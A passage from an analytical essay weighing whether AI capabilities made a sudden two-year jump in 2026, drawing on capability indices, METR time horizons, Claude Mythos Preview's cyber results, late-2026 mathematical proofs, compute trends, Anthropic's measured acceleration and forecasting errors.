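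Since then the records have stayed close to a straight line. Thirteen reasoning models set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, and none was more than six weeks ahead of the line or eight weeks behind it. In May 2025, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* warned that progress might slow once reinforcement learning had grown to use the compute available for it. The index showed no sign of a slowdown up to June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. No public model had beaten that score by mid-August, which left the record almost two months behind the line.

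At the current rate of 14 points a year, a jump equal to two years of progress would be a gain of 28 points in one release. The whole rise from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 was 26 points, and it took 21 months and a dozen further records.

### What a two-year jump in time horizon would look like

METR estimates a model's time horizon by giving it tasks that take skilled humans different amounts of time and finding the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Time horizons grow by doubling, so one model's lead over another in months is the number of doublings between them multiplied by the doubling time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, a two-year lead is 24 / 3.6 = 6.7 doublings, or a time horizon about 100 times as long (2^6.7).

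Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. A model two years ahead of them would have a horizon of around 2,700 hours, which is well over a year of full-time work. The size of a two-year jump depends heavily on the doubling time, and METR (2026) found several different doubling times when it revised its task set in January.

| Period | Doubling time | Two years of progress |
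|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 13-fold |
| 2023 to 2025 | 131 days | 48-fold |
| 2024 to 2025 | 89 days | 300-fold |
| Estimate of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 100-fold |

The steps between leading models have been much smaller than any of these. In January, METR estimated horizons of 121 minutes for OpenAI's o3, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, so each step was less than a doubling. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, a little over twice that of Opus 4.5. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the interval around this estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration may be noise. Even at 66 hours, the step from Opus 4.5's central estimate would have been about 12-fold, equal to just under two years of progress at the slowest rate in the table.

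The long tasks are the weakest part of this evidence. METR's January set had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Records of real work also give shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* found that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

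Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate both what AI can do at work and how fast it is improving. He is right about what AI can do, since a 50% horizon of under four hours is far below 27 hours. His claim about the rate of improvement is harder to judge. By October the agents were doing better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length they could manage at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. At METR's pace it would have nearly quadrupled. OpenAI's figures contain no jump close to a hundredfold.

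### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-known candidate for a jump in 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview. In April Anthropic released it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software, and reported a leap in its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later in April, was about three months ahead.

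Most of the benchmarks test exploitation, the step of turning a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview could often get a target computer to run code of its choosing, which earlier models could rarely do. In one simulated network, it completed the whole attack in three attempts out of ten, while every other model failed all ten. Because an attack takes many steps, all-or-nothing scoring may be making a moderate gain in reliability look like a sudden new ability.

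The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it searched better than the tools he had used before.

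Epoch AI notes that an early checkpoint of Anthropic's Mythos, a copy saved partway through development, was very close to GPT-5.5 on these tests. The released model's lead therefore appeared during development, and anyone testing checkpoints could have watched it grow. Some of the public disagreement about Mythos arose because people had seen results from different versions and thought they were discussing the same one.

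A seven-month lead is less than a third of what would count as a jump, and the top of the interval is about half. The lead is also in just one skill. Claude Fable 5, the general-release model of the same class, was two weeks ahead of the trend line on the general index when it came out in June. If Mythos Preview could already have earned that score in April, it was about two and a half months ahead.

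### The proofs of October and November

The mathematical results of late 2026 are harder to judge, because there is no scale for converting a famous theorem into months of progress. The time a problem has been open is a poor measure of the ability needed to solve it. A proof is also either valid or not, so the models that failed have no partial scores to show how close they came.

The best evidence is that several laboratories reached this level almost together. If one training run had put one company two years ahead, its rivals would probably not have caught up within weeks. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of the company's algorithm on 16 October without human input. The blogger thezvi reports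 in *AI #196* that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge, and that Google was also producing proofs by late November.

Earlier models had also been getting close. By September, models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Those problems are much easier than the Riemann hypothesis, but they were the hardest test in common use.

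The companies have disclosed little about how they trained the models behind the proofs. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October, so the company had new models around the time of the proofs. Outsiders don't know how much of the progress came from better models and how much from using more computation on each problem. The first computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17.4 million lines, and Claude later cut it to 76,000. The first version was about 230 times as long as the shortened one, which suggests a vast amount of checkable work more than a single elegant insight, though machine-written proofs can be long for other reasons.

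### Better models without much bigger runs

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is less than five times the compute of GPT-4, which finished training before March 2023. If training compute for those models had grown fourfold a year, as it did for the largest training runs, it would have increased 64-fold in three years.

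OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories use the loss from text training to set common limits on their progress. Kaplan objected that models with nearly the same loss can differ enormously in ability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the numbers he used for OpenAI's models. The scores are on Anthropic's own version of the capability index.

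| Model | Loss after text training | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no improvement in text training. The gain took 11 months; at the older rate of 6.4 points a year, it would have taken about three and a half years. Total compute grew somewhat, since reinforcement learning also uses compute. GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss of the four models but scored 12 points below o3.

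This supports Byrnes on one point. A change in how a model learns can produce years' worth of progress without a much larger computing cluster, so the need to buy chips does not by itself prevent a jump. But the gain, though large and fast, came in steps. OpenAI released o1-mini and o1 between GPT-4o and o3, and rivals released models of similar strength.

Low training compute also leaves room for a sudden increase. A company that trains leading models with under 10^26 operations could probably afford a much larger run if a new method made one worthwhile, just as DeepMind gave AlphaGo far more hardware than older Go programs had used. But Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company that needs its chips for experiments would have to give up some experiments to do a giant run.

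*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, describes OpenAI's chart of its models' loss. The loss hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5. It started to improve again with GPT-5.3, and by GPT-6.2 the total gain was very large. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the chart is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. If the chart is right, in early 2026 OpenAI went from mainly improving the later stages of training to improving text training as well. The capability index kept rising on the same trend through those months, so a change in the source of progress need not change the trend.

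### Anthropic's acceleration

METR's assessment of Anthropic describes the largest departure from trend in 2026, which was a faster rate of improvement. Between August and October, METR's staff spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They found that Anthropic's models had been gaining points on the company's index at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

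So a model from October 2026 was ahead of one from October 2025 by about two years of progress at the old rate. Many models came between them, so the gain wasn't a jump. The three unreleased models finished training roughly six weeks apart. At twice the old rate, each would be ahead of the one before it by what used to be about three months of progress. If only the latest model had been released, it would have looked like a jump to outsiders.

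A lasting acceleration also needs a cause that keeps acting, because a single better algorithm raises capabilities once and progress then continues at the old rate. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't account for how long it has lasted. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Its best guess is that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Employees using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, which is hard to reconcile with progress only twice as fast unless people overestimate such gains or other parts of the work limit their effect.

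The headline estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

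Epoch AI's public scores suggest that some of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with the frontier. Claude Opus 4.5 was almost four months behind the trend for record-setting models when it came out in November 2025, and by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 was on it. The score of Anthropic's best public model rose 12.5 points in those six and a half months, or 23 points a year, compared with 14 a year for the frontier as a whole. But catching up can't explain any progress that the later, unreleased models made beyond the rest of the field.

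### Why a steady trend still surprised people

AI progress repeatedly surprised many people during these two years. In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened and found that almost everybody had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, were furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In March 2025, Todd had extrapolated the trend to the end of 2026 and expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath. They reached 94% three months before that date.

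A steady gain in ability can produce an error of that size, because the percentage of problems a model solves doesn't rise in a straight line. Suppose a model's odds of solving a typical problem on some test triple every four months.

| Month | Odds of success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 81 | 1% |
| 8 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 16 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 24 | 9 to 1 | 90% |

A forecaster in month 8 has seen the score rise by nine percentage points in eight months. Extending that rise in a straight line gives about 28% in month 24, but the true score that month is 90%. Nothing sudden happens to the model in this example. Being surprised by an AI system is therefore weak evidence of a jump. Most experts failed to foresee the results of 2026, but that doesn't show that they broke the trend.

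### What these measures could miss

All these calculations assume that each point on a scale represents the same amount of ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has this property, so whether a gain looks large or small depends partly on the choice of scale. Counting how long rivals took to match the leading model avoids this problem, because it uses only the order of the models. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 kept its lead over other companies' models for eleven and a half months, until Claude 3 Opus, and o1 kept its lead for three and a half months, until Gemini 2.5 Pro. Imitation makes catching up faster than leading, so these times may understate the leads. Still, no company's model has stayed ahead for close to two years.

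Benchmarks can also hide a jump until somebody writes harder questions, because a much stronger model would score barely higher on a test that current models almost pass. Mythos Preview came close to the maximum on several older cybersecurity tests, which made it look similar to GPT-5.5 until newer tests separated them. A jump in scores might cover only part of what general AI requires, because most benchmarks use tasks that a program can check. When METR added tasks that call for judgement, its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models also did worse than people at assessing philosophical arguments.

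Secrecy limits the evidence more than any of this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders learned this almost four months late, and only about the one company that had invited METR in. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by arguing that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. A company would redact a better learning algorithm for the same reason. METR did see the redacted material, but cautions that much of it had several plausible interpretations.
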